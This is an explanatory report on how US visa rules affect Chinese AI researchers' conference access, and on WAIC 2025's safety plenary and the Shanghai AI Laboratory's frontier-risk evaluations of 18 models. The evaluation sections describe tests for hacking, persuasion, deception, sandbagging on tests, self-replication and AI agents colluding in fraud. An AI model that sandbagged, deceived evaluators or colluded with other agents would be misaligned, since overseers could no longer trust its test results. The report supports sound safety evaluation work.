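Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The proclamation defines it broadly, as acquiring and diverting foreign technologies to advance China's military capabilities, and names no universities. The Secretary of State identifies the people it covers, in his or her "sole discretion". It exempts permanent residents, spouses of US citizens, people whose entry is in the national interest, and people doing research in fields that would not help the Chinese military. Someone who studies how to stop models from deceiving their users might qualify for the research exemption, but the government decides which fields count.

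The proclamation stays in force until a president ends it, and it has remained in force through a change of administration. The University of Massachusetts (2020) was still updating its guidance on it in August 2024. AAU, which represents leading research universities, and 40 other associations wrote to the State Department about reports that officials were applying the proclamation very broadly and delaying students' careers and research projects.

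The proclamation does not mention B visas, so a researcher from a military-linked university in Harbin can still apply for one to attend a conference in San Diego. A consular officer cannot refuse the application because of the proclamation alone, but can still order a security check.

The proclamation affects conferences indirectly, through Chinese researchers who already live in the United States. For example, a doctoral student at Berkeley who has a bachelor's degree from that university in Harbin and an expired F visa can stay and study, because the visa is needed only to enter the country. But after a trip to Shanghai for WAIC, the student would need a new visa to return, and the proclamation would then apply, so the cautious choice is to skip the conference.

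### The measures of 2025 and 2026

In a statement on 28 May 2025, which Mondaq reproduces in full, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including students with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". Most of the coverage was about this promise. The statement also announced closer scrutiny of "all future visa applications" from mainland China and Hong Kong, which matters more for conferences because it includes applications for a week's visit.

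Boston University's *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025) warned students that there was no guidance on what counted as a critical field or how officers would judge a case. At a press briefing the next day, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce declined to give examples of the fields (Ambrose, 2025, *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*). About 277,000 Chinese students were in the country at the time.

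Rubio had stopped the scheduling of new student visa interviews the day before, while the department prepared new rules on checking social media (Fortune, 2025). The rules, issued on 18 June, required applicants for F, J and M visas (M is for vocational students) to make all their social media accounts public so that officers could read them. The rules did not cover B visas.

The State Department revoked more than 6,000 student visas in the spring and summer of 2025, according to the immigration lawyers' association AILA. That figure covers every nationality and includes some revocations from before Rubio's statement, so it doesn't measure the statement's effect. The Daily Herald found that the government also issued many fewer visas to students and exchange visitors between January and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, with the largest drops for India and China. The newspaper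 listed several causes, including the interview pause, the new vetting and a shortage of State Department staff.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security changed the rule that let foreign students and exchange scholars stay in the US for as long as their programme lasted. The old rule ends on 15 September 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. Slashes Visa Time Limits for Foreign Students, Chinese Journalists* (2026). The new maximum is four years, according to L'Orient Today's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students*, and many American doctorates take longer than that.

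| Rule | Conference visitor (B visa) | Student or visiting scholar (F or J visa) |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed intent to immigrate | Yes | Yes |
| Administrative processing | Yes | Yes |
| Extra checks in some high-technology fields (June 2018) | Probably | Yes |
| Proclamation 10043 (June 2020) | No | Above undergraduate level, with a link to military-civil fusion |
| Revocation of Chinese students' visas (May 2025) | No | Students |
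| Closer scrutiny of all applications from China and Hong Kong (May 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Public social-media accounts (June 2025) | No | Yes |
| Interview in the home country | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed length of stay (September 2026) | No | Yes |

Two more measures from the summer of 2026 concern research partnerships rather than visas. On 23 July the Pentagon published a new list of 130 foreign institutions, 88 of them Chinese, that it accuses of "problematic activities". China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University were added. Two of the speakers at Concordia AI's 2024 safety forum in Shanghai came from Shanghai Jiao Tong. A consular officer deciding whether to order a security check could presumably take the list into account. In August the White House was moving to restrict federally funded research with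 China, according to Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

### How many people are refused

The State Department publishes yearly refusal rates for B visas by nationality. *Visa Refusal Rate as an Institutional Accessibility Signal* (Li, 2026) pairs the Chinese figures with the number of visitor visas issued in mainland China. The rate for 2025 comes from the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*.

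| Fiscal year | Refusal rate, Chinese applicants | Visitor visas issued, mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8.50% | 1,147,737 |
| 2015 | 10.03% | 2,228,750 |
| 2018 | 17.00% | 1,243,515 |
| 2019 | 18.22% | 1,021,730 |
| 2021 | 79.09% | 2,153 |
| 2024 | 25.37% | 649,238 |
| 2025 | 20.21% | no final figure when Li wrote |

The refusal rate for Chinese applicants rose from about one in twelve in 2013 to one in four in 2024. Most of the rise before the pandemic came in small yearly steps that began well before 2018, so the high-technology checks can't explain all of it. The 2021 figure is an exception, because consulates were barely working during the pandemic.

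The rate then fell by five points in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. Only the last four months of that period came after Rubio's statement, so the drop does not show that the statement had no effect.

Comparing refusal rates between countries can also be misleading. The British rate for 2025 was 20.44%, slightly higher than the Chinese one, but most British visitors don't need a visa. Those who do apply are an unusual group, and some apply because they have already had trouble with US immigration. Hong Kong's rate was only 7.72%.

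For conferences, the main problem with the official rate is how the department calculates it. Law and Border's *State Dep't Statistics on B Visa Refusals for Chinese Nationals* explains that the rate counts only each person's most recent application and leaves out any refusal the applicant later overcame, including by clearing administrative processing. In a hypothetical group of 100 Chinese authors applying to attend a December conference, officers approve 70 at the interview, refuse 20 for intent to immigrate and send 10 for a security check. Eight of those ten get their visas in February. The group's official refusal rate is 22%, but 30 people missed the conference.

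The figures also leave out people who never apply. Li suspects that a high refusal rate discourages people from applying the next year, and found that visa numbers tended to grow more slowly, or fall faster, after years with more refusals (a correlation of −0.67). With only six years of data before the pandemic, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

All these numbers cover Chinese visitors in general, with no separate count of AI researchers or safety researchers. An AI researcher may do better than the average applicant because of a formal invitation and an employer who pays, or worse because of the security checks. The limited evidence about AI researchers in particular comes mostly from conference organisers. When NeurIPS announced its second site for 2025, it mentioned the visa difficulties that "some attendees" had had in the past few years, but didn't give their number or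 nationalities.

### A second site in Mexico City

That second site was in Mexico City. NeurIPS had never before run an official conference in two cities, and the organisers attributed the change to "skyrocketing attendance" and visa difficulties. They offered about 500 places in Mexico City, with priority for researchers with accepted papers who could not travel to San Diego.

NeurIPS's *Mexico City Satellite Conference* lists, for 30 November to 5 December, about 240 posters, eight workshops, eight tutorials and a live stream from San Diego. The number of posters doesn't measure how many authors were refused US visas, because some people may have preferred Mexico City for other reasons, and some who were refused may not have reached Mexico either.

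Time zones may have influenced the choice of Mexico City. CSPaper's *Should NeurIPS Enable Paper Presentations in Europe?*, a forum post that collects researchers' comments, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on early talks about a satellite "outside the US but in a similar timezone". The time difference between the sites was only two hours, so people in Mexico City could follow the San Diego talks live. But most American evaluators were presumably in San Diego, so people in Mexico City couldn't talk to them in person afterwards.

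Some researchers had been organising alternatives for years. NeurIPS endorsed local meetups during the pandemic and then stopped, but a group in Paris has continued since 2021 with a two-day event in the week before the main conference. *Towards decentralized ML conferences*, a 2025 essay, uses the Paris event as a proof of concept for a system of regional hubs. It argues that hubs would give people more countries to try for a visa, better discussions and shorter flights. In December 2025, another group of European researchers held an independent spin-off called EurIPS.

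By then, people were staying away from the United States for reasons besides visas. Briefly's *Scientists skip key US meetings* reports that attendance at several of the largest American science conferences fell in 2025 or was likely to fall in 2026, partly because some researchers were avoiding the country over the Trump administration's policies. NeurIPS, however, had more attendees than it could fit in one building and would probably have needed more space anyway, so it is hard to say how much of its expansion abroad is due to visas.

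### Three cities in 2026

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December and in Atlanta and Paris on 9 December. In its registration guide, NeurIPS says it wants to give people around the world fair access, and it doesn't mention visas.

A Chinese author can now ask to present at NeurIPS in Sydney or Paris, which would avoid the US visa system, but may not be given either city. Each accepted paper in the main tracks has one guaranteed place, for a presenter whom the authors name before they know whether the paper is accepted. They also give a preferred city. If that city fills up, NeurIPS allocates the remaining slots partly at random, taking "necessity and preference" into account, and it warns that not everyone will get their first choice. After that, nobody can change the presenter or the city. An author who is assigned to Atlanta and is then delayed by administrative processing of their visa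 can cancel the registration but can't have a colleague present the poster instead.

NeurIPS expects presenters to attend in person, so video is not a standard alternative for researchers who are refused visas. A team with members in both countries can choose the presenter who can most easily enter the host country. The paper still gets a poster, but a Chinese co-author who can't attend misses the chance to meet other researchers there.

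Workshops are harder still to attend, and they matter most here because safety evaluators present much of their work at them. Each workshop paper comes with one reserved place, at the site where the workshop is held. Reviewers usually decide on workshop papers late, and NeurIPS warns that authors who wait for that decision before applying for a US visa will very likely not get an answer from the consulate in time. It advises them to register and apply as early as possible, before they know whether their paper will be accepted, and has extended the cancellation deadline for those who do. Doctoral students have the most to gain from workshops but are probably the least able to pay for a registration they may not use.

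### Canada and other hosts

Canada is the obvious alternative for a conference that wants to stay in North America, but it has visa problems too. IJCAI, a long-established international AI conference, met in Montreal in 2025. The CSPaper post quotes its organisers as promising a satellite event in Guangzhou "to accommodate researchers unable to enter Canada". This is one secondhand report without numbers, so it can't show whether Canada refuses Chinese researchers more or less often than the United States does. But the organisers evidently expected enough people to miss Montreal to justify a second event.

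A satellite venue in Guangzhou almost completely solves the visa problem for Chinese authors, since most of them can get there by train, but it does much less to bring Chinese and American researchers together. If a Chinese team presents a paper on deception tests in Guangzhou while the people most likely to criticise it are in Montreal, the two groups may not talk to each other.

Visas can be an obstacle in Australia too. NeurIPS tells people to apply six to eight weeks before they travel and suggests sending evidence of earlier trips abroad and attendance at similar events, neither of which a student on a first foreign trip has. The two simpler Australian permits are open only to holders of certain passports.

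Moving a conference abroad can also shut out researchers who already live in the United States. In the same CSPaper discussion, David Marx raised the risk that border officers would not let some researchers back in if they travelled. A Chinese postdoc in Boston may find it easy to attend in Atlanta but risky to travel to Paris, while a former classmate in Beijing may find Paris easier to reach than Atlanta. Holding the conference at several sites helps both of them attend, though not in the same place. Some Chinese researchers also need permission from their employer or government to leave China, whichever foreign city hosts the conference.

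### Security and openness

The US government says it restricts visas to keep American technology from reaching the Chinese military. Proclamation 10043 says that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdocs, in a "wide-ranging and heavily resourced campaign" to acquire that technology. In 2025, a State Department official told Axios that China had "exploited our visa system for decades" and that many students had come to steal intellectual property (*U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students*, 2025).

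Ambrose reports that Senator Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thinks Chinese students have to hand over what they learn when they go home, "whether they like it or not", because the Chinese government can threaten their families. If Risch is right, interviewing applicants about their motives is not much use, because an honest person can be coerced as easily as a dishonest one.

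Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national roundtable on science and security, answered this in testimony to Congress in 2025. Zuber accepted that the Chinese government could target a student's family, but knew of no evidence that this had caused a significant loss of scientific information. Intelligence agencies may know of cases they can't publish. Zuber also listed what the United States gains. About 80% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the country ten years later, and 43% of doctorate-holders in the US science and engineering workforce were born abroad.

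The two sides are closer on military-linked universities than these quotations suggest. MIT doesn't take postdocs from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the military, and Zuber called such limits sensible. Yaqiu Wang, a former Human Rights Watch researcher, writes in ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) that the espionage threat is real and that there are good reasons for some US restrictions, but that they should not lead to the persecution of innocent scientists. The two sides disagree mostly about how far restrictions should go beyond the obvious cases. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, complained that the Pentagon's July list now includes universities without a traditional role in defence.

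Nearly all of these arguments concern people who stay for years, and they apply less well to conference visitors. Someone who spends two years in an American laboratory sees unpublished code and failed experiments, while a conference visitor mostly hears papers that will be online anyway, so the security case for refusing the visitor is weaker. Zuber's case for letting people in is also weaker, because conference visitors go home after a week and don't add to the American workforce. The United States benefits instead from conversation with them, such as when its researchers ask a Shanghai team how it chose its test settings.

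Safety evaluation is a slightly special case because attackers could use some of its methods to get past a model's safeguards. A government could reasonably want to prevent some conversations about those methods. Refusing visas is a crude way to do that, since consular officers decide on people rather than topics. Evaluators who know the most dangerous methods can also choose not to describe them to strangers at a conference.

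## July 2025: Shanghai publishes test results and few US laboratories attend

Chinese evaluators can easily attend a conference in Shanghai, but Americans have to decide whether to travel. Americans had more reason than usual to attend the World AI Conference of 26 to 28 July 2025, because it held its first plenary session on safety and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 models, nine of them American. Several well-known North American professors took part, but the large American laboratories barely appear in the public record of the event.

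### The first plenary on safety

Safety took up about as much of the programme as before. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of the conference, counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among more than 100, compared with 15 in 2024. What changed was its rank. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference for the second year running, and one of the two plenary sessions on the first day was about "Development and Safety". No earlier WAIC had devoted a main forum or plenary explicitly to safety. (Concordia AI hosted one of the forums and co-wrote some of the documents launched that week, so it had an interest in the event going well.)

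CnAISDA ran the three-hour session, its first big public event since its launch in February. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that little had been published about the network. At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, an official of the national planning commission, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before, and it probably makes the network a more attractive partner for foreign safety institutes, most of which are government bodies.

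In a speech, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu was well placed to have CAICT develop a test for this risk, but the speech alone doesn't show that it had started to do so.

The plenary also produced a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies first signed in December 2024. The commitments include testing models and keeping safety teams. Five companies, including Honor, Vivo and ZTE, joined the original 17. The new text adds a promise to take part in international dialogues and exchange good practice in assessing risks. It also calls for stronger assessment of misuse in high-risk situations, but it drops an earlier mention of AI agents and does not define the frontier risks it refers to. CAICT published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but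 Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company does.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the American computer scientist David Patterson took part in the plenary. In the conference's main forum, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins joined a panel with Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist less known for speaking about safety, also spoke at the main forum. He had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April, and he said that an AI system in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control.

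### Yellow lines and red lines

Zhou used the other plenary, on science, to announce a group of safety projects called SafeWork. One of them was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which his laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. It is a guide for developers of general-purpose models, similar in kind to the safety frameworks of American companies. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, sorts the risks into four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt. Within these, evaluators test seven areas:

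- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents, such as joint fraud

None of the seven covers accidents, for example a model that misjudges a situation while running a power grid.

The framework uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses the yellow line, after which the developer has to provide much stronger evidence of safety.

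The two lines create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

Evaluators decide where the lines go by describing a threat in three parts: the environment the model runs in, the source of the threat, and the abilities the model would need. For hacking, the environment might be a computer with attack tools and internet access, the source a moderately skilled criminal, and the abilities coding, planning and knowledge of security. The same model could therefore be more dangerous in one setting than in another. In practice, the evaluators mostly converted test results into a "safety score" from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and checked whether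 it fell below the yellow line.

### Eighteen models

The laboratory published the results in the first edition of the technical report by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested 18 models available up to 10 July 2025: nine from the American companies Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one from Mistral in France. Thirteen had open weights. In many of the tests, they ran three models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

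Before testing for danger, the researchers measured the models' ordinary ability on 12 benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science and similar subjects, which let them plot ability against safety for each risk. They relied heavily on published tools, including Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, so evaluators in other countries could repeat much of the work.

The results differed a lot from one area to the next:

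| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Evaluators could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
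| Collusion | Tested, but without a zone |

### Testing models on hacking

The first cyber test used CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each task, the player has to break into a target system and find a piece of secret text called the "flag". The tasks cover areas including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering.

The evaluators gave each model a Linux machine with security tools, internet access and permission to install more software. The model chose a command, read the output and chose another. It had one run at each task, with a limit of 30 messages and three chances to submit a flag. The instructions were minimal and gave no hints about where the weakness was.

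DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 of the 40 tasks, or 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved nine. The smallest Llama and Qwen models solved none. Liu and colleagues put the yellow line at a safety score of 0.6, which a model reaches by solving 16 tasks, or 40%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75 (1 − 0.25), so it stayed in the green zone, six tasks short of the yellow line.

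Most of the tasks the models solved were easy. Competition organisers record how long the fastest human team needs for each task, and the models rarely solved one that had taken that team more than 11 minutes. However, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 solved a 42-minute task, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved a 132-minute one. The models were also poor at recovering from mistakes. Of 90 successful runs, 83 succeeded with the first flag submitted.

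Qwen-3-32b solved two tasks without reasoning and seven with it, but its scores on multiple-choice questions about security barely changed. A tester who asked only those questions would have missed most of the increase in hacking ability.

A second test, PACEbench, was closer to a real attack. Models had to find the vulnerable machine among several, move through a network in stages, or get past active defences. Some could find and break into the vulnerable machine, but none completed an attack from start to finish. Every model stayed on the safe side of this test's yellow line too.

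The report's summary puts every model below the yellow line for cyberattacks, but in the underlying chapter the evaluators write that they can't rule out that frontier models have crossed it. They advise developers of models near the line to add safeguards anyway. Their caution makes sense because the test used only one run of 30 messages, and extra runs might have brought the best models much closer to 16 tasks.

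### Testing models on persuasion

To test persuasion, the evaluators recruited 8,913 people. Each participant discussed three topics, chosen at random from nine, with a model. The topics were contested but not party-political, and included nuclear power, a ban on disposable plastics, gene editing of unborn babies, and the use of AI in court decisions.

The participant first rated a statement from 1 (disagree) to 10 (agree). The model then posed as a helpful assistant and, over more than five turns, argued for the statement if the rating was 5 or below and against it if the rating was 6 or above. Afterwards the participant rated the statement again. Any move in the intended direction counted as successful persuasion, so a change from 2 to 3 counted even though the participant still disagreed.

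The yellow line was a success rate of 60%. Here are the nine models with published results for human participants, beside their hacking scores:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved | Conversations with successful persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| *Yellow line* | *40%* | *60%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without reasoning) | 22.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning) | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% | 57.4% |
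| o4-mini | 22.5% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5% | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 7.5% | 41.1% |

In tests with human participants, only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed into the yellow zone, and two other models came close. Yet Liu and colleagues placed most models in that zone, citing the models' effective influence on people. That conclusion seems to depend on another experiment, in which the models argued about the same nine topics but tried to persuade o4-mini instead of a person. Eight of the ten models succeeded more than 60% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 93.7%. But the evaluators concluded that language models are easier to persuade than people and can't directly stand in for them.

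The report's figures for how far people moved are harder to use. It gives an average shift of 1.83 points for Qwen-2.5-72b, which probably covers only the people who moved as intended. About 28% of that model's conversations moved people the wrong way, so if the average covered everyone, the 41% whom the model persuaded would have had to move by an average of more than five points on a ten-point scale.

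The experiment also lacked a comparison group. Some people would probably have changed their rating after talking to a human campaigner, reading a leaflet or thinking about nuclear power for ten minutes. Chris Meserole had advised evaluators in Shanghai the year before to measure what a model adds to what people could already do, but this design can't show that. It can rank the nine models against each other, which is useful to a developer checking whether a new version has become more persuasive.

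### Biology, chemistry and collusion

Concordia AI's staff ran the biological and chemical tests. Their yellow lines had a firmer basis because they could compare models with human experts. On a benchmark for finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, experts had scored 38.4% and o4-mini scored 45.1%. All the models, including a small Qwen model that fits on a single graphics card, beat the experts' 60.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge.

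The combined score for biological knowledge depends heavily on how evaluators combine the results. It averages the error rates on two knowledge tests and the refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. Llama 3.1 8B made errors on 28.4% and 52.0% of the knowledge questions and refused 100% and 74.0% of the dangerous requests. Its average is about 64%, on the safe side of the 55% yellow line. But it is an open-weight model, and retraining can remove refusals, as Tse and colleagues later stressed in their own framework. Without refusals, its score would be about 20%.

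Refusals were inconsistent even in closed models. On one set of openly dangerous chemistry questions, GPT-4o refused 10.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.2% and Qwen-2.5-72b 1.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 29.5% of that set but 93.9% of another, so either result alone could be misleading.

Liu and colleagues did not claim that the models could now give weapon-makers practical help. They cited earlier studies in which people with a model did no better than people with only the internet, even though the models answered many of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They had not run such a trial, so they could not rule the yellow zone in or out.

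In the collusion test, ten AI fraudsters targeted 100 ordinary AI users on a simulated social network. When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, they defrauded 41% of the users if they could coordinate and 17% if they could not. The evaluators set no yellow line for this test because the danger depends on the people and institutions around the models as well as on the models.

The deception tests checked whether models contradict what they otherwise treat as true, and whether they deliberately do badly on tests. The second behaviour affects every other result, because a model that hides its ability to hack, for example, will seem safer than it is.

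### What the red-line result means

The report found that no model crossed a red line, but for hacking and persuasion the evaluators had no test that could have shown a crossing. They wrote that existing cyber benchmarks are too unrealistic to judge whether a model has crossed the red line, and that security experts should help make that judgment. An experiment made up of single conversations also cannot test for mass manipulation. The finding is probably right for the models of mid-2025, but the evaluators inferred it from the models' failures on much easier tasks.

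The yellow lines have a different weakness. The evaluators based the lines for hacking and persuasion, which they called preliminary, on the results they had just collected. A line is more convincing if evaluators draw it before they see the scores, because otherwise they may unintentionally place it where most models pass. Developers who adopt the same lines for their next models will not have this problem.

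The evaluators disclosed most of the other limits. They had not tried very hard to draw out the models' full abilities. They tested the closed models through the companies' online services, where hidden filters may have changed the answers. They also expected the results to become outdated quickly, and noted that newer models already had worse safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion.

### The second edition

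In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published an update that tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and eight Chinese models. They added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, for a total of 32 environments. Models still failed hacking tasks that needed long planning. The evaluators also found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects if only 1 to 5% of the examples in a later round of training were flawed.

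The new edition covers remedies more than the first did. One training method cut the effect of persuasion on a model's opinions by up to 62%. Safety reminders in the prompt were much less effective, and agents that had learned bad habits from their own memory or tools mostly kept them despite the reminders.

The update makes it hard to track how the earlier results have changed. Its persuasion tests have models persuade other models, which, according to the first edition, are a poor substitute for people. It also covers only five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry, where the 2025 results were least settled. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has since reported, based on a separate monitoring platform, that several models crossed a key threshold in 2026.

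### Tests that other countries would accept

WAIC 2025 also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. One was to build systems for testing and evaluating risk, with shared platforms for safety tests that countries mutually recognise. Others covered sharing threat information, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and international exchange of good practice.

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's test instead of repeating it, as countries do for some electrical goods and medical devices. If this applied to AI models, a Chinese developer could have a model tested once, in Shanghai, and use the certificate abroad, and an American developer could use an American certificate in China. Evaluators would first have to agree on settings such as the message limit in a hacking test. Otherwise, an American agency would have little reason to accept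 a green result from Shanghai.

Concordia AI saw strong support for joint testing in the plan but was unsure it would have any effect, because it came out in the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and so did not clearly bind any ministry. The plan also named no body or mechanism to carry it out. At the same conference, Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai, which might have carried out the plan, but the proposal had no timetable and few details at that point.

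### A closed workshop on early warning

A yellow line warns only the developer who runs the test. If a laboratory in one country finds that its model can do something dangerous, somebody has to decide whether to tell other governments, whom to call and how much to reveal, since the details may help an attacker.

Six organisations held a workshop on "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI" alongside WAIC: Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, and two Tsinghua institutes, CISS and the Institute for AI International Governance. According to Concordia AI, participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations in China, elsewhere in Asia, Europe, and North and South America. They met under the Chatham House Rule. The workshop shows that Chinese and Western institutions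 were willing to discuss warnings together, but Concordia AI's account includes no conclusions, so it is unclear whether they agreed on anything a laboratory could use.

### Who came from the United States

The clearest evidence of American attendance is the list of people Concordia AI names. Russell, Hadfield and Patterson came from academia. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former research head at Microsoft, met Shanghai's party secretary before the opening. Schmidt then proposed red lines for AI and personnel exchanges in a main-stage conversation.

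The recap identifies no one as a representative of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The closest link to a large American laboratory is Dan Hendrycks, who signed the statement of the scientists' dialogue held in Shanghai that week. He advises Elon Musk's company xAI and runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The recap also mentions no US official, although ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations attended a meeting in Shanghai. Because the recap is not an attendance list, engineers from American companies may have visited the exhibition, and one or two may have been at the closed workshop, which had guests from industry and from North America.

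Concordia AI doesn't discuss why so few US laboratories attended, so any explanation is an inference. Fear of travelling to China can't fully explain it, because government travel warnings and worries about being questioned or kept from leaving would apply as much to the professors who took part as to company engineers. Rules attached to federal research grants might deter some university evaluators, but they would not explain the absence of company staff.

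Employers' security rules fit the pattern better. An engineer at a frontier laboratory may know how an unreleased model works and carry a laptop that can access its code. A company worried about theft could reasonably tell such people not to travel to China, whereas a university has less to protect and less power over where its professors go. Companies may also have seen little benefit in attending, particularly if they feared criticism at home for appearing at a Chinese state event.

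Timing probably helped the scientists attend. Their dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July and WAIC opened the next day, so they could go to both on one trip. Timing is a weaker explanation for the laboratories' absence, because whatever kept them away was probably in place before the summer of 2025. Sam Altman had spoken to the Beijing conference in 2023 by video, and Concordia AI's forum at WAIC in 2024 had no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

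Their absence mattered particularly for the test results. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to cross the persuasion line with human participants, and the Shanghai evaluators did not know whether hidden filters had affected the closed models they tested. An evaluator from Anthropic could have helped answer that question in person.

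## 2025 and 2026: safety workshops beside the machine-learning conferences

On 26 April 2025, three months before the Shanghai conference, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta attended a scientific meeting in Singapore with researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Tsinghua. ICLR was in the city that week, so many of them probably had another reason to be there. Safety researchers often hold their own meetings alongside the big machine-learning conferences, and some of those meetings are open to anyone who can write a good four-page paper.

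### How a workshop gets onto the programme

Researchers who want to run an official workshop send the conference a short proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, asked for up to three pages on the topic and two on the organisers, who could number at most eight. Reviewers assess the proposals, and the workshop chairs decide which to accept. NeurIPS (2026) accepted between 21.5% and 25.4% of proposals, depending on the city.

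ICML was stricter, accepting 44 of 247 workshop proposals (18%) for 2026. Neu and Paquette, who describe the process in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (2026), chose the workshops themselves, without outside reviewers. At least 60 of the proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles. ICML's call for proposals gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to stand out, which may be why safety workshops tend to have narrower subjects, such as the ways AI agents fail.

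The organisers of an accepted workshop then invite speakers and usually call for papers. Agents in the Wild (2026), a workshop on the safety of AI agents at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro, took papers until 5 February and promised decisions by 1 March. Authors could submit papers of ten pages or four, and the reviewers did not see their names. The workshop received 235 submissions and its organisers expected 800 people to attend, according to *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, ICML's announcement of the next edition in Seoul.

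Evaluators have good reasons to present unfinished work at a workshop first. Workshop deadlines fall months after those of the main conference, which matters when the models in a paper may be out of date within half a year. NeurIPS intends its workshops for discussing work in progress, and tells organisers not to accept work already published at other machine-learning conferences. Workshop papers also stay out of the official proceedings, so authors can fix problems the audience found and submit the paper to a main conference later.

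Neither the US nor the Chinese government picks the papers, and researchers in either country can submit without an invitation from the other's government. According to the guidance by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, ICLR's four workshop co-chairs for 2026 came from Google DeepMind, Princeton, Delft and Tsinghua, so a scientist in Beijing helped choose the programme. Authors may still need a visa to attend. ICML lets a speaker whose visa was denied give the talk by video, while NeurIPS allows at most one hour of remote talks per workshop, for unforeseen emergencies.

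However, an open call does not guarantee that researchers from both countries will take part. All eight organisers of the Rio workshop worked at American universities, and none of its invited speakers was listed with an affiliation in China.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, holds its alignment workshops just before big conferences, outside their official programmes. It puts together the workshop programme itself and asks people who want to attend to register their interest. This probably makes for better talks, but it is harder for newcomers to get onto the programme.

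### Singapore, April 2025

FAR.AI held its Singapore workshop on 23 April 2025, the day before ICLR opened. FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 150 researchers and over 40 presentations. Speakers included Noam Brown and Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI and staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

In one talk, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois presented CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. His team rebuilt 40 real software systems with known weaknesses and sorted the possible attacks into eight categories. Agents succeeded in about 10% of cases when they weren't told what the weakness was. They had succeeded more than half the time on earlier benchmarks. That summer, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluators also found existing hacking benchmarks too unrealistic.

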